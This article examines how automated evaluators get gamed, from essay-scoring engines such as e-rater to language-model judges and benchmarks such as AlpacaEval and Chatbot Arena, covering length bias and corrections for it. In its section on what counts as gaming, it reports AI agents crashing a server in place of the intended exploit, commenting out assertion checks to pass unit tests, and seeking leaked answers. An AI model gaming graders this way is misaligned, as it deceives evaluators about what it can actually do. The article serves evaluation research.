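# Gaming and robustness of automated evaluators, from essay scoring to AI model evaluation

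## What automated evaluators measure and what it means to game them

An automated evaluator is a program that assigns a score or a pass to a piece of work without a human reading it. Testing companies have used them on student essays since the 1990s, programmers run them on code, and AI developers use them to score their models' answers. The student, company or AI system being scored gains from a higher score, and sometimes the score goes up without any change in the work.

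*Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) documents a small example from a benchmark for AI-generated computer games. The benchmark scored each game by averaging a model's ratings of a set of demonstration scenes. One game scored 59.1, but when the researchers left out two of its scenes, the score rose to 60.7 without any change to the game. Eleven of the selections they tried scored higher than the full set, as did twelve when another model supplied the ratings. The average is usually a fair guide to how good a game is, which is what the designers wanted to measure, but it also depends on which scenes someone chooses to submit.

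Ellis Page named these two quantities sixty years ago. He had taught high school English in the early 1950s and, according to Viadero (1995) in *Making the Grade*, spent his weekends grading papers, which the math teachers did not have to do. In December 1964 he started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut to see whether a computer could do the grading. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page used the word "trin" for a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. Computers of the time could not measure a trin directly, so they measured a "prox", an approximation or correlate of the trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

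In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) replaces Page's coinages with the more common words "construct" and "proxy". The construct is the quality that a score's designers want to measure, such as writing ability or correctness. A proxy is a measurable feature they use in its place because the two usually occur together. Perelman compares a proxy to a room lined with bookshelves. The room's owner is probably well read, but interior decorators also buy books by the foot.

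### How a piece of work becomes a number

Essay engines still work much as Page's did. He took 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 and had at least four teachers rate each one independently. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each, among them the number of commas, the number of spelling errors and the average length of a word. Multiple regression then combined the measurements into a predicted score:

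$$\hat{s} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

Each *x* is one prox and each *b* is a weight. The regression finds the weights that minimize the total squared gap between the predictions and the teachers' ratings across the sample.

Average word length alone correlated .51 with the ratings, and the number of commas .34. The 30 proxes together reached .71. Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays and had the program grade 138 others. He printed the correlations between five unlabelled judges, four of them human, and in the title asked which one was the computer. The correlations ran from .44 to .61, and he called the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. Page used the teachers' ratings in place of the trin, so his program approximated ratings that were themselves an approximation of the quality of the writing.

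E-rater, the engine that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999, has fewer features with a clearer rationale. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, list measures of grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organization, development and vocabulary. To compute the grammar feature, the program counts the errors, adds one, divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe the last step, a linear regression like Page's that turns the feature values into a predicted score. The score depends only on those values, so computer-generated nonsense with the right values can score well.

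A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score another system's output. Zheng and colleagues formally introduced the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). One of their prompts supplies a reference answer, which is known to be correct. It instructs the judge to compare the assistant's answer with the reference, correct any mistakes, explain its assessment, and then output a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format so that a program can extract the number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference particularly for factual tasks, where the judge may not know the answer. The other common design shows the judge two responses and asks which is better. Counting how often each system wins then gives a numerical score.

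Page could list his 30 proxes in a table, but nobody can do that for a language-model judge. Its proxies are whatever properties of a text affect the model's output, and the people who wrote the prompt may not know what those are.

An executable test runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and checks the results against conditions, called assertions, that a programmer has written. If every assertion holds, the work passes. According to NIST, the US standards institute, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this type, requires AI agents to fix real past issues in open-source software libraries. An agent's score is the share of issues it fixes. Elegant wording cannot help a wrong program pass. But the test measures correctness only on the inputs somebody thought to test, as a proxy for the construct, which is correctness on all inputs. A sorting function that handles the three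 test cases correctly and fails on every other input gets full marks.

Developers also mix the types. *CreativeGame* (2026), a system that generates games, computes its reward as a weighted sum of seven signals. A language model's rating of the game's creativity has a weight of 0.15, most of the other signals concern the game's mechanics, and the reward is halved if the game fails a runtime test. Page's equation is also a weighted sum, but the *CreativeGame* researchers set the weights in advance instead of fitting them to human ratings.

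### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Developers of essay engines and language-model judges usually defend them by showing that the scores agree with human scores. Attali and Burstein, who built e-rater's second version, thought this insufficient. They pointed out that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and "clearly, such a system is not valid." *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) describes a valid score as one that measures the skill the test developer designed the test to measure.

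The agreement came from essays that Page's students wrote for teachers, with no reason to use longer words for a computer's benefit. Students who knew more words probably also tended to write better, so long words and high ratings occurred together. The regression captured that association, but not why it held or what would keep it in place. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, make the related criticism that the method selects and weights features to best predict one particular group of readers' ratings, usually without a worked-out theory connecting those features to good writing. If students learn which features count, they can use long words without having the ability that used to accompany them, and the original weights will then be wrong.

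Page raised this problem in 1966, when he asked whether a shrewd student could "just put in the proxies" (quoted in Beigman Klebanov and Madnani). He and a co-author later listed it among the standard objections to automated essay scoring, describing it as the worry that the computer succeeds only with essays written in good faith. Forty years after Page first raised it, Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study that had tested it directly.

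High agreement with human raters can hide a judge's failure to catch bad output, even when no one is trying to exploit it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a judge that usually approves output may look accurate when defects are rare. If 5 answers in 100 are worthless and a judge approves all 100, it agrees with careful human raters 95 percent of the time, but its false acceptance rate, the share of worthless answers that it accepts, is 100 percent. This does little harm on ordinary work, but a great deal once the party being scored has a reason to produce worthless answers.

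Balanced test data keeps the more common label from inflating agreement scores, but it doesn't show whether a judge can be gamed. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 language models with five judge prompts on 534 labelled entries, with similar numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs. The better combinations of model and prompt agreed closely with the human labels. Biskupski and Kleber say they did not investigate whether the judges resist attack. Their result is good evidence about the outputs they collected, but provides very little evidence about outputs that someone has tuned to the judge.

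Human ratings are a shaky proxy for the construct. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount a 1961 study in which 53 distinguished readers, from English professors to business executives, sorted student essays by merit without being given a definition of merit. The readers fell into five groups, which gave priority to ideas, form, flavor, mechanics or wording. An engine fitted to the average of such readers' ratings mixes their priorities. Attali and Burstein preferred to compare scores with other measures of the same students' writing, and knew of two studies that had done so. In one, the machine scores tracked the other measures about as well as human scores did; in the other, somewhat less well. This is better evidence than agreement on a single essay, but neither kind of evidence shows how the engine scores students who write for the machine.

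The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when the scores become the goal. Neither man estimated how quickly a measure degrades. How far a particular score degrades depends on how easily the party being scored can produce the measured features without the quality they stand for, and finding that out requires evidence about each evaluator.

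### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in the construct the score is meant to measure. Suppose that, among essays written in good faith, a score of 5 corresponds to a certain level of writing. A student who changes an essay so that its score rises from 4 to 5 has gamed the scorer if the writing still falls short of that level, even if the change improved the essay a little.

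Intent plays no part in this definition. A student may follow a coach's advice without meaning to cheat, and it is unclear what intent would mean for some AI systems. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written in late 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also defines cheating by its effect on the validity of the measurement. They use "grader gaming" only for exploiting flaws in the scoring system, and class an agent's search for leaked answers as "solution contamination". Under the broader definition, both are gaming, because neither requires the skill the test is meant to measure.

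Honest improvement can look like gaming. In Tes' *Tired of marking, try a computer*, a student named Rousselin submits a psychology paper to a grading program and gets feedback to define the term "superiority effect" and explain what it does. He adds the definition, and his grade immediately jumps to an A. He made the change to raise his automated score, but if the definition was right, the paper also improved and nothing improper happened. Distinguishing such a case from gaming requires a held-out check, a test of real quality that neither the evaluator nor the scored party has access to during scoring. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* proposes such a check for AI systems that revise a game repeatedly against one judge, testing whether the gains survive in withheld scenarios, independent engine checks and human review.

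Random scoring error can also raise a score without any improvement in the work. *CreativeGame* reports that a change from 7 to 8 out of 10 in a language model's score was not statistically distinguishable from noise. This kind of error lowers scores as often as it raises them, so it tends to average out over many pieces of work, whereas gaming only raises them. Someone who resubmits the same work until the error happens to be favorable is gaming, because they have found a way to raise the score.

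Tampering is interference with the scoring program, its files or the score it records, such as editing a test so that it always passes. CAISI's logs contain a purer case of gaming, in which the grader ran exactly as programmed. The benchmark asks agents to exploit a known vulnerability in a server, but some agents instead crashed the server with a generic flood of requests, and the grader counted that as success. These successes made up at least 4.8 percent of the logs on that benchmark. Denying the scored party access to the scoring files prevents much tampering, but it would not have prevented these crashes from being counted as successes.

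Gaming can differ only slightly from tampering. Hamin and Edelman also found agents that commented out assertion checks to pass unit tests. This was gaming if the assertion was in the code the agent was supposed to repair, but tampering if it was in the test.

### Two hard cases

E-rater's organization feature, as Attali and Burstein describe it, measures how far an essay falls short of a five-paragraph template: an introduction, three body paragraphs that each pair a main point with a supporting idea, and a conclusion. A fourth main point does not raise the score. A student whose essays used to wander may well write more clearly after learning this form, and then deserves the higher score. But a student who splits an argument that needs two long steps into three thin ones to fit the template gets a higher score for a worse essay.

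So the definition can classify individual changes as gaming or not, but it can't classify a whole technique such as the five-paragraph essay. It also requires someone to say what the test is supposed to measure. Attali and Burstein designed the feature for persuasive and informative essays, and if the test is supposed to measure command of that school genre, the five-paragraph form is part of the skill. Perelman thinks writing tests should measure communication with a reader, and he regards the form as a rigid constraint that machine scoring would force on teachers. People who hold these two views can agree on every fact about a student's essay and still disagree about whether the student gamed the test. A reasonable check is to give the same student a task that the five-paragraph form does not fit.

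Headings in a chatbot's answer are harder to classify, because adding them can be both an improvement and gaming. They help readers find the right step in a long set of instructions but clutter a two-sentence reply. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to add headings everywhere, and the average rating from a language-model judge rises by a full point, but the headings help readers only slightly with long answers and not at all with short ones. Part of that increase is earned and the rest is gaming, and the judge's score alone isn't enough to separate them. Asking people which version they prefer may not settle the matter either, since a tidy layout can sway them too. It would be better to test whether they can do the task using the answers.

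## Length

Length is easy to measure and change. In e-rater, it affects the score through two features. The organization feature increases with the number of elements of the five-paragraph template in an essay, and the development feature is the average number of words in an element. The number of elements times their average length is roughly the length of the essay, so a longer essay will usually score higher on at least one feature. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* cites two ETS researchers who found in 2008 that both features followed total word count so closely that word count could replace them.

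Developers don't intend language-model judges to favor longer answers, and the preference shows up only when someone tallies the verdicts. AlpacaEval's developers tallied them for their automatic chatbot benchmark, using about 650 instructions that four people had also judged. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, when two answers clearly differed in length, their GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68 percent of the time, a judge built on Llama 3 70B 79 percent, and human annotators 64 percent. The developers also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the majority of the annotators 62.2 percent of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7 percent of the time.

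The longer answer may well be the better one, so these figures don't show that anyone is biased. Length is a fair signal of quality when writers aren't aiming for it. An argument takes some space to develop, and a student who knows the language and has something to say will usually write more in half an hour. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, studied timed English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Among the essays on which two trained ETS raters agreed exactly, 195 scored 2 out of 5, and only 15 of those were in the longest third. Of the 350 that scored 4, 218 were in the longest third and 22 in the shortest.

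Perelman thinks the association between length and score comes mostly from time limits. In the data he assembled, length accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they have an hour, and 10 percent or less when they have 72 hours. He also cites a study of untimed psychology papers with a 1,250-word limit, in which length accounted for 1.7 percent. These numbers come from different tests and different students, so the differences between them can't be attributed to time limits alone. A word limit also makes papers similar in length, so length can explain little of the variation in their scores. Still, if length is informative only under some writing conditions, a scoring engine that learned its weights from 25-minute essays will misjudge students who write under other conditions or for other reasons.

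### Repeated paragraphs

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS invited 27 people to try to fool its essay-scoring engine, e-rater. The writers, who included students, linguistics professors and ETS writing specialists, answered prompts from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked each for essays that would score higher than they deserved and essays that would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what any writer had intended, also scored the 63 essays.

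E-rater scored 26 of the 30 essays in the "too high" group above the readers' average, eight of them by two points or more on a six-point scale. The largest gaps were for essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with the first sentence reworded, a few words substituted and the other sentences reordered. The two readers' scores correlated .82 with each other, but only .42 and .37 with e-rater's.

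The 26 successes are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Six were gaps of half a point, which is within the ordinary disagreement between readers. The writers also succeeded with only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low, so e-rater may have scored unusual essays too high in general. And few students have a description of the scoring program when they take an exam. But copying a paragraph takes no knowledge of linguistics, and a schoolboy in Virginia thought of much the same trick on his own.

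FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* reports that Zachary VanDerwerker tried out a new ETS scoring system at his school. The prompt was to describe the school for people who had never been there. He submitted eight identical paragraphs, each repeating the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" eight times. He received a 4, the highest score, which by ETS's criteria means that an essay develops its ideas with specific, relevant details and has some variety in its sentences. His mother, who campaigned for changes to Virginia's tests, then answered a prompt about the qualities of a good friend with the opening of a Stephen King story. It earned a 3. When she pasted the same paragraphs in twice, it earned a 4. The second copy was the only difference between her two submissions, which makes the comparison clean, although a campaigner's family is not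 a random sample of users.

Verbatim repetition is easy for a program to detect. According to Powers and colleagues, later versions of e-rater flag essays that contain it and send them to human raters. This filter blocks the easiest way to add words but doesn't change the scoring equation, so a student who restates each point in new sentences would probably pass the filter and still get credit for length.

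### Newer essay scorers

Many newer engines replace hand-picked features with a neural network that learns directly from scored essays, but length can still inflate their scores. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained the language model DeBERTa on 15,528 school essays that humans had scored from 1 to 6. On new essays, it agreed closely with the human raters (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they pasted a second copy of each essay after the first, the average score rose by 0.93 points. A third copy brought the gain to 1.28 points. Nearly 80 percent of the doubled essays gained at least a point. Essays from the middle of the scale gained most, and that is where a point is most likely to decide whether a student passes.

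The same model resisted other kinds of padding. Adding a paragraph of impressive-sounding nonsense lowered the average score by 0.05 points, and adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered it by 0.09. Scrambling all the words lowered it by 2.10 points, but shuffling an essay's paragraphs lowered it by only 0.06. The model therefore depends heavily on how nearby words fit together and hardly at all on how the parts of an essay follow one another. That may be why adding a second copy of an essay didn't lower its score, since each copy is well written and only the repetition is absurd.

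Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got the opposite result with a differently built system. Their test presents a situation, such as two friends who clash while leading a group project, and asks what the people in it should do. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check each answer for particular features, such as collaborative behavior, and a regression turns the features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added text to the end of 545 answers from 318 students and scored them again. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the change in the average score in standard deviations.

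| Added text | Average words | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Doubling an answer lowered its score slightly, and restating the scenario made answers 77 percent longer without raising their scores. This fits the design, because if the model scores suggestions about how to settle the conflict, a second copy adds nothing new to score. Ravindran and Choi's model, by contrast, learned from overall ratings of ordinary essays, where longer essays tend to be better and doubled essays presumably never occur. The stock sentence did raise scores a little, perhaps because it mentions conduct that the test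 is meant to reward.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one scoring system and one test with very short answers. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They added the same few kinds of text to every answer. A student who kept adjusting the padding after each score would be harder for the system to handle.

### Length and human raters

Scoring engines are trained on human ratings, so they pick up any preference the raters have for longer essays. To test for such a preference, Fleckenstein and colleagues combined 2,722 students' English grades, reading and listening test scores, and opinions of their own writing into a measure of proficiency. Together with background variables such as gender and cognitive ability, this measure explained 38 percent of the variation in trained raters' scores. Adding word count raised that to 62 percent. Among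 equally proficient students, those who wrote more tended to get higher scores.

That could be bias, or the proficiency measure could have left something out. It contained no direct test of writing, and some students who read and listen equally well surely differ in how well they write. To test for bias, the researchers gave 84 trainee teachers nine essays each, chosen so that short, medium and long essays had the same scores from the expert raters. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70, the opposite of what would be expected if they liked length for its own sake. Among the weakest essays the difference was larger, 2.33 against 1.49.

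Either the trainees marked long essays down, perhaps because a longer text in a foreign language contains more mistakes, or the experts scored long essays too generously and the trainees didn't. Fleckenstein and colleagues favor the first explanation because they find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters. They think it was at least partly reasonable for the experts to reward length in a timed test. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its only measure of an essay's quality is the experts' own score. It's also unclear whether training reduces length bias, since the researchers cite two comparisons in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did.

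A scoring engine can also exaggerate patterns it learns from human raters. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite data from a US national writing test in which statistically fitted e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did. A similar exaggeration occurred with chatbots.

### Correcting a chatbot's score for length

People who compare chatbot answers also tend to overlook flaws in answers that look complete. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short. AlpacaEval's designers knew that their judge preferred long answers but didn't correct for this because their human annotators did too.

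The second version of AlpacaEval sends 805 instructions to the model under evaluation and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) say that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit its biases far more than the human preferences behind them would have allowed. They shifted the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers just by changing the prompt. It won only 22.9 percent of comparisons when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

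Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *m* is the evaluated model, *b* the baseline, *x* the instruction, and *z* an answer. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. In the first term, θ is each model's general strength. The second term contains the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation (std). Because of the tanh function, extra length adds almost nothing beyond a certain point, and φ is the weight given to length for this model. In the third term, γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline,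 and ψ is how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. If the two answers are equally long, the tanh is zero and the length term disappears. The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions made without the length term for all 805 instructions, expressed as a percentage.

In March 2024, the leaderboard included a small open model from Snorkel that wrote 16 candidate answers to each instruction and kept the best-rated one. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline, and its win rate was 34.9 percent. If all instructions are assumed to be equally difficult, the third term is zero. With a strength difference of −0.85, a length weight of 0.29, and a typical answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.29 × tanh(1), or about 0.22. The predicted win rate is then logistic(−0.85 + 0.22), or about 35 percent, with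 the length term and logistic(−0.85), or about 30 percent, without it. These inputs are only illustrative, but Dubois and colleagues report a corrected win rate of 30.0 percent, which moved the model down eight places. The correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and moved it up 20 places.

The correction also made it less profitable to ask for longer answers:

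| Model | Concise answers: raw → corrected win rate | Standard answers: raw → corrected | Detailed answers: raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction has a large effect on the baseline and a smaller one on the weaker models. The gap between GPT-3.5's concise and detailed answers grew slightly in percentage points, though it shrank relative to the model's score. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a weak model may give better answers when asked for detail, and the correction should preserve that improvement.

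Dubois and colleagues checked their corrected ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters liked length as well. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. Arena already used a logistic regression to turn votes into rankings, and "style control" adds terms to it:

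$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot s_{AB}\right)$$

Each β is a model's strength. The list *s* contains the differences between the two answers in length and in markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, and γ holds a weight for each difference. The regression estimates strengths and weights together. The new ranking uses only the strengths, and it differs from the ranking without the style terms. Arena uses the same style weights for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each one.

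So corrected AlpacaEval scores had a 0.98 correlation with the votes of people who were themselves swayed by style. Removing the judge's preference for length still brought the scores closer to those votes, most likely because the judge's preference was stronger than the voters'. Dubois and colleagues add that the largest drops in score were among open models trained on preference ratings, which would make sense if the models' developers had been exploiting the benchmark.

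### The limits of a correction

Both methods remove an average effect. Suppose a chatbot gives a long answer to a question about filing taxes, where the extra length consists of necessary steps, and to a question about boiling an egg, where it is padding. If the judge prefers both long answers, the regression cannot distinguish the two cases, so it will remove some of the credit the chatbot earned on the tax question. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. That may be the wrong comparison for a task that needs a long answer.

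To estimate what a model's win rate would be at another length, the regression also needs examples of that model writing both long and short answers. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has such examples. If a model always writes long answers, its corrected score is partly a guess about answers it never gives.

Correcting for length can create a new way to game the score. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, appropriately low for a chatbot that mostly outputs fragments. But because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, a simple regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if its answers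 were longer. This gave a corrected win rate of 25.9 percent. The researchers then added a penalty that keeps the length weight small, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. The corrected rate fell to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw one.

Length control adjusts only for length. Researchers later obtained a high length-controlled win rate by giving the same answer to every instruction. Arena has had to add to the features it controls for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* notes that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment to the regression. Arena acknowledges in the post that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers for other reasons. The same problem arises with every added feature, and developers can still turn to features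 that the regression doesn't include.

### Length bias in recent judges

Recent studies disagree about how much length still affects AI judges' verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts. They found no correlation above 0.011 between the difference in answer length and a judge's verdict. They conclude that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical concern. However, they tested only one prompt and one measure of bias, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off.

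For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answers (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), while Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) favored the longer ones. With only 50 pairs, chance alone can move a score by nearly 0.3 in either direction, so Claude and GPT-4o may have no preference, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance alone.

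Both of those models were also among Norman and colleagues' judges, with correlations of 0.0011 and 0.0025, so the contradiction must come from the tests, not from progress between generations of models. MT-Bench pairs differ in quality as well as length. If better answers tend to be longer, even a judge that scored only quality should show some positive correlation, so values this close to zero for all 21 judges are hard to explain. Soumik's test holds the content fixed and is the better guide to whether padding helps an answer, at least for those five judges, all of which date from 2024 or 2025. The judges also didn't reward length blindly. When Soumik cut off good answers partway through, all five chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

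Judges that work with images or sound show the same weakness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges of combined text and images are swayed more by a wordier version of the same answer than by the order of the two answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested as a judge of spoken replies preferred the longer of two replies that people had rated equal. This preference barely affected the ranking of the systems, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no system benefited more than the others. If one developer deliberately made its own system's replies longer, that system would benefit more than the others.

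For most of Soumik's judges, formatting mattered more than length. When two answers had the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude and Llama all favored the markdown version over the plain prose one, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

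## Stock phrases, memorised passages and keywords

Besides repeating paragraphs, a student can pad an essay with wording that fits any topic and carries no argument, which ETS researchers call shell language. For example, the sentence "There is some truth on both sides of this debate, but a careful look at the evidence makes one position more convincing" would fit an essay on school uniforms or nuclear power. A little shell language helps, because a phrase like "on the other hand" shows the reader where an argument is going. But a test taker can memorize whole paragraphs of it and add a few words about the topic during the test.

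Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a program that detects shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays, in which test takers either took a position on a general topic or evaluated a short piece of reasoning. They checked the program's output against the opinions of two scoring experts, then used the output to select essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, but the researchers attribute this to leniency in the original scoring.

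Human raters determine GRE scores, and since 2008 e-rater has only checked them. So the study suggests that shell language didn't fool the human raters, but it doesn't show whether shell language would fool e-rater.

### The score gap for mainland China

E-rater scored essays from China much higher than human raters did, and memorized text may be the reason. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes two ETS studies of the gap. The first compared e-rater with human raters on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. ETS considered a gap of up to 0.10 standard deviations acceptable for any group of test takers, but for China, e-rater's scores on the issue essay were as much as 0.60 standard deviations above the human ones. In the second study, issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters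 on the six-point scale.

Because of such gaps, ETS chose not to count e-rater's score toward the result. If e-rater and the human rater differ by more than half a point, a second person scores the essay, and the test taker gets the average of the two human scores.

An ETS passage quoted in TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes* suggests one possible explanation for differences between human and e-rater scores, which is that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorize large chunks of generic, grammatical text. Human raters may recognize the text as somewhat off topic and give it a fairly low score, though not a zero, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure.

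Two comparisons support this. The gap was much smaller for test takers from Taiwan, who also speak Chinese, so the influence of Chinese on their English is probably not the cause. The gap was also smaller on the argument essay, which must respond to a particular piece of reasoning and so leaves less room for generic text.

Other evidence points to e-rater's weights. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might refuse a high score to any essay with serious language errors, however well organized, but in e-rater's sum good organization can make up for the errors. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the same study found that e-rater was less severe than people on language errors and overvalued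 organization and development. A group of students who write long, orderly essays with many mistakes would then get higher scores from e-rater than from people, even if they had memorized nothing.

Different weights could also explain a gap in the other direction. E-rater scored African American test takers' argument essays up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did, which memorized text can't explain. The comparison with Taiwan is also less clear, because The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which e-rater tended to inflate scores on the TOEFL, an English test, for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as China. Students in all these places may memorize passages for the TOEFL, but then the explanation no longer depends on anything specific to mainland coaching schools.

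The two explanations predict different results. If many students memorize the same passages, their essays will share sentences, which ETS has software to find. If memorization causes the gap, the gap should be large in mainland essays that contain matched passages and small in the rest. Deleting the matched sentences should also lower e-rater's scores much more than human scores. If the weights cause the gap, it should also appear in essays without matches and in essays with similar errors and organization from other countries.

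ETS has since added a focused question to its prompts, such as what unstated assumptions an argument depends on, partly to discourage general memorized responses. If the gap stayed the same under these newer prompts, memorization would be a less likely cause. ETS tried them on 17,356 essays and found that e-rater agreed with human raters about as well as before. But the summary breaks the results down by type of question, not by country, and the test takers were volunteers whose essays didn't count, so they had little reason to use memorized text. Memorization is still a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but these results don't show how much.

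### Rare synonyms and words from the prompt

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the words in an essay themselves and scoring it again. Bejar, Flor and colleagues did this with vocabulary in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (2014). To simulate a student who memorizes impressive words and substitutes them for plain ones during the test, they used a program to replace up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. According to Cahill and colleagues, 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

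This is a weak version of the strategy, since 5 percent of a 400-word essay is only 20 words. Cahill and colleagues list e-rater's feature for sophisticated vocabulary as NWF_MEDIAN. If it is a median, as the name suggests, changing one word in 20 will barely move it. Rounding may also have hidden small gains, since an unrounded regression score would change at least slightly whenever a feature did. The result is good evidence that using a few rare words does little for an e-rater score, but it doesn't show what would happen if a student replaced a third of the words.

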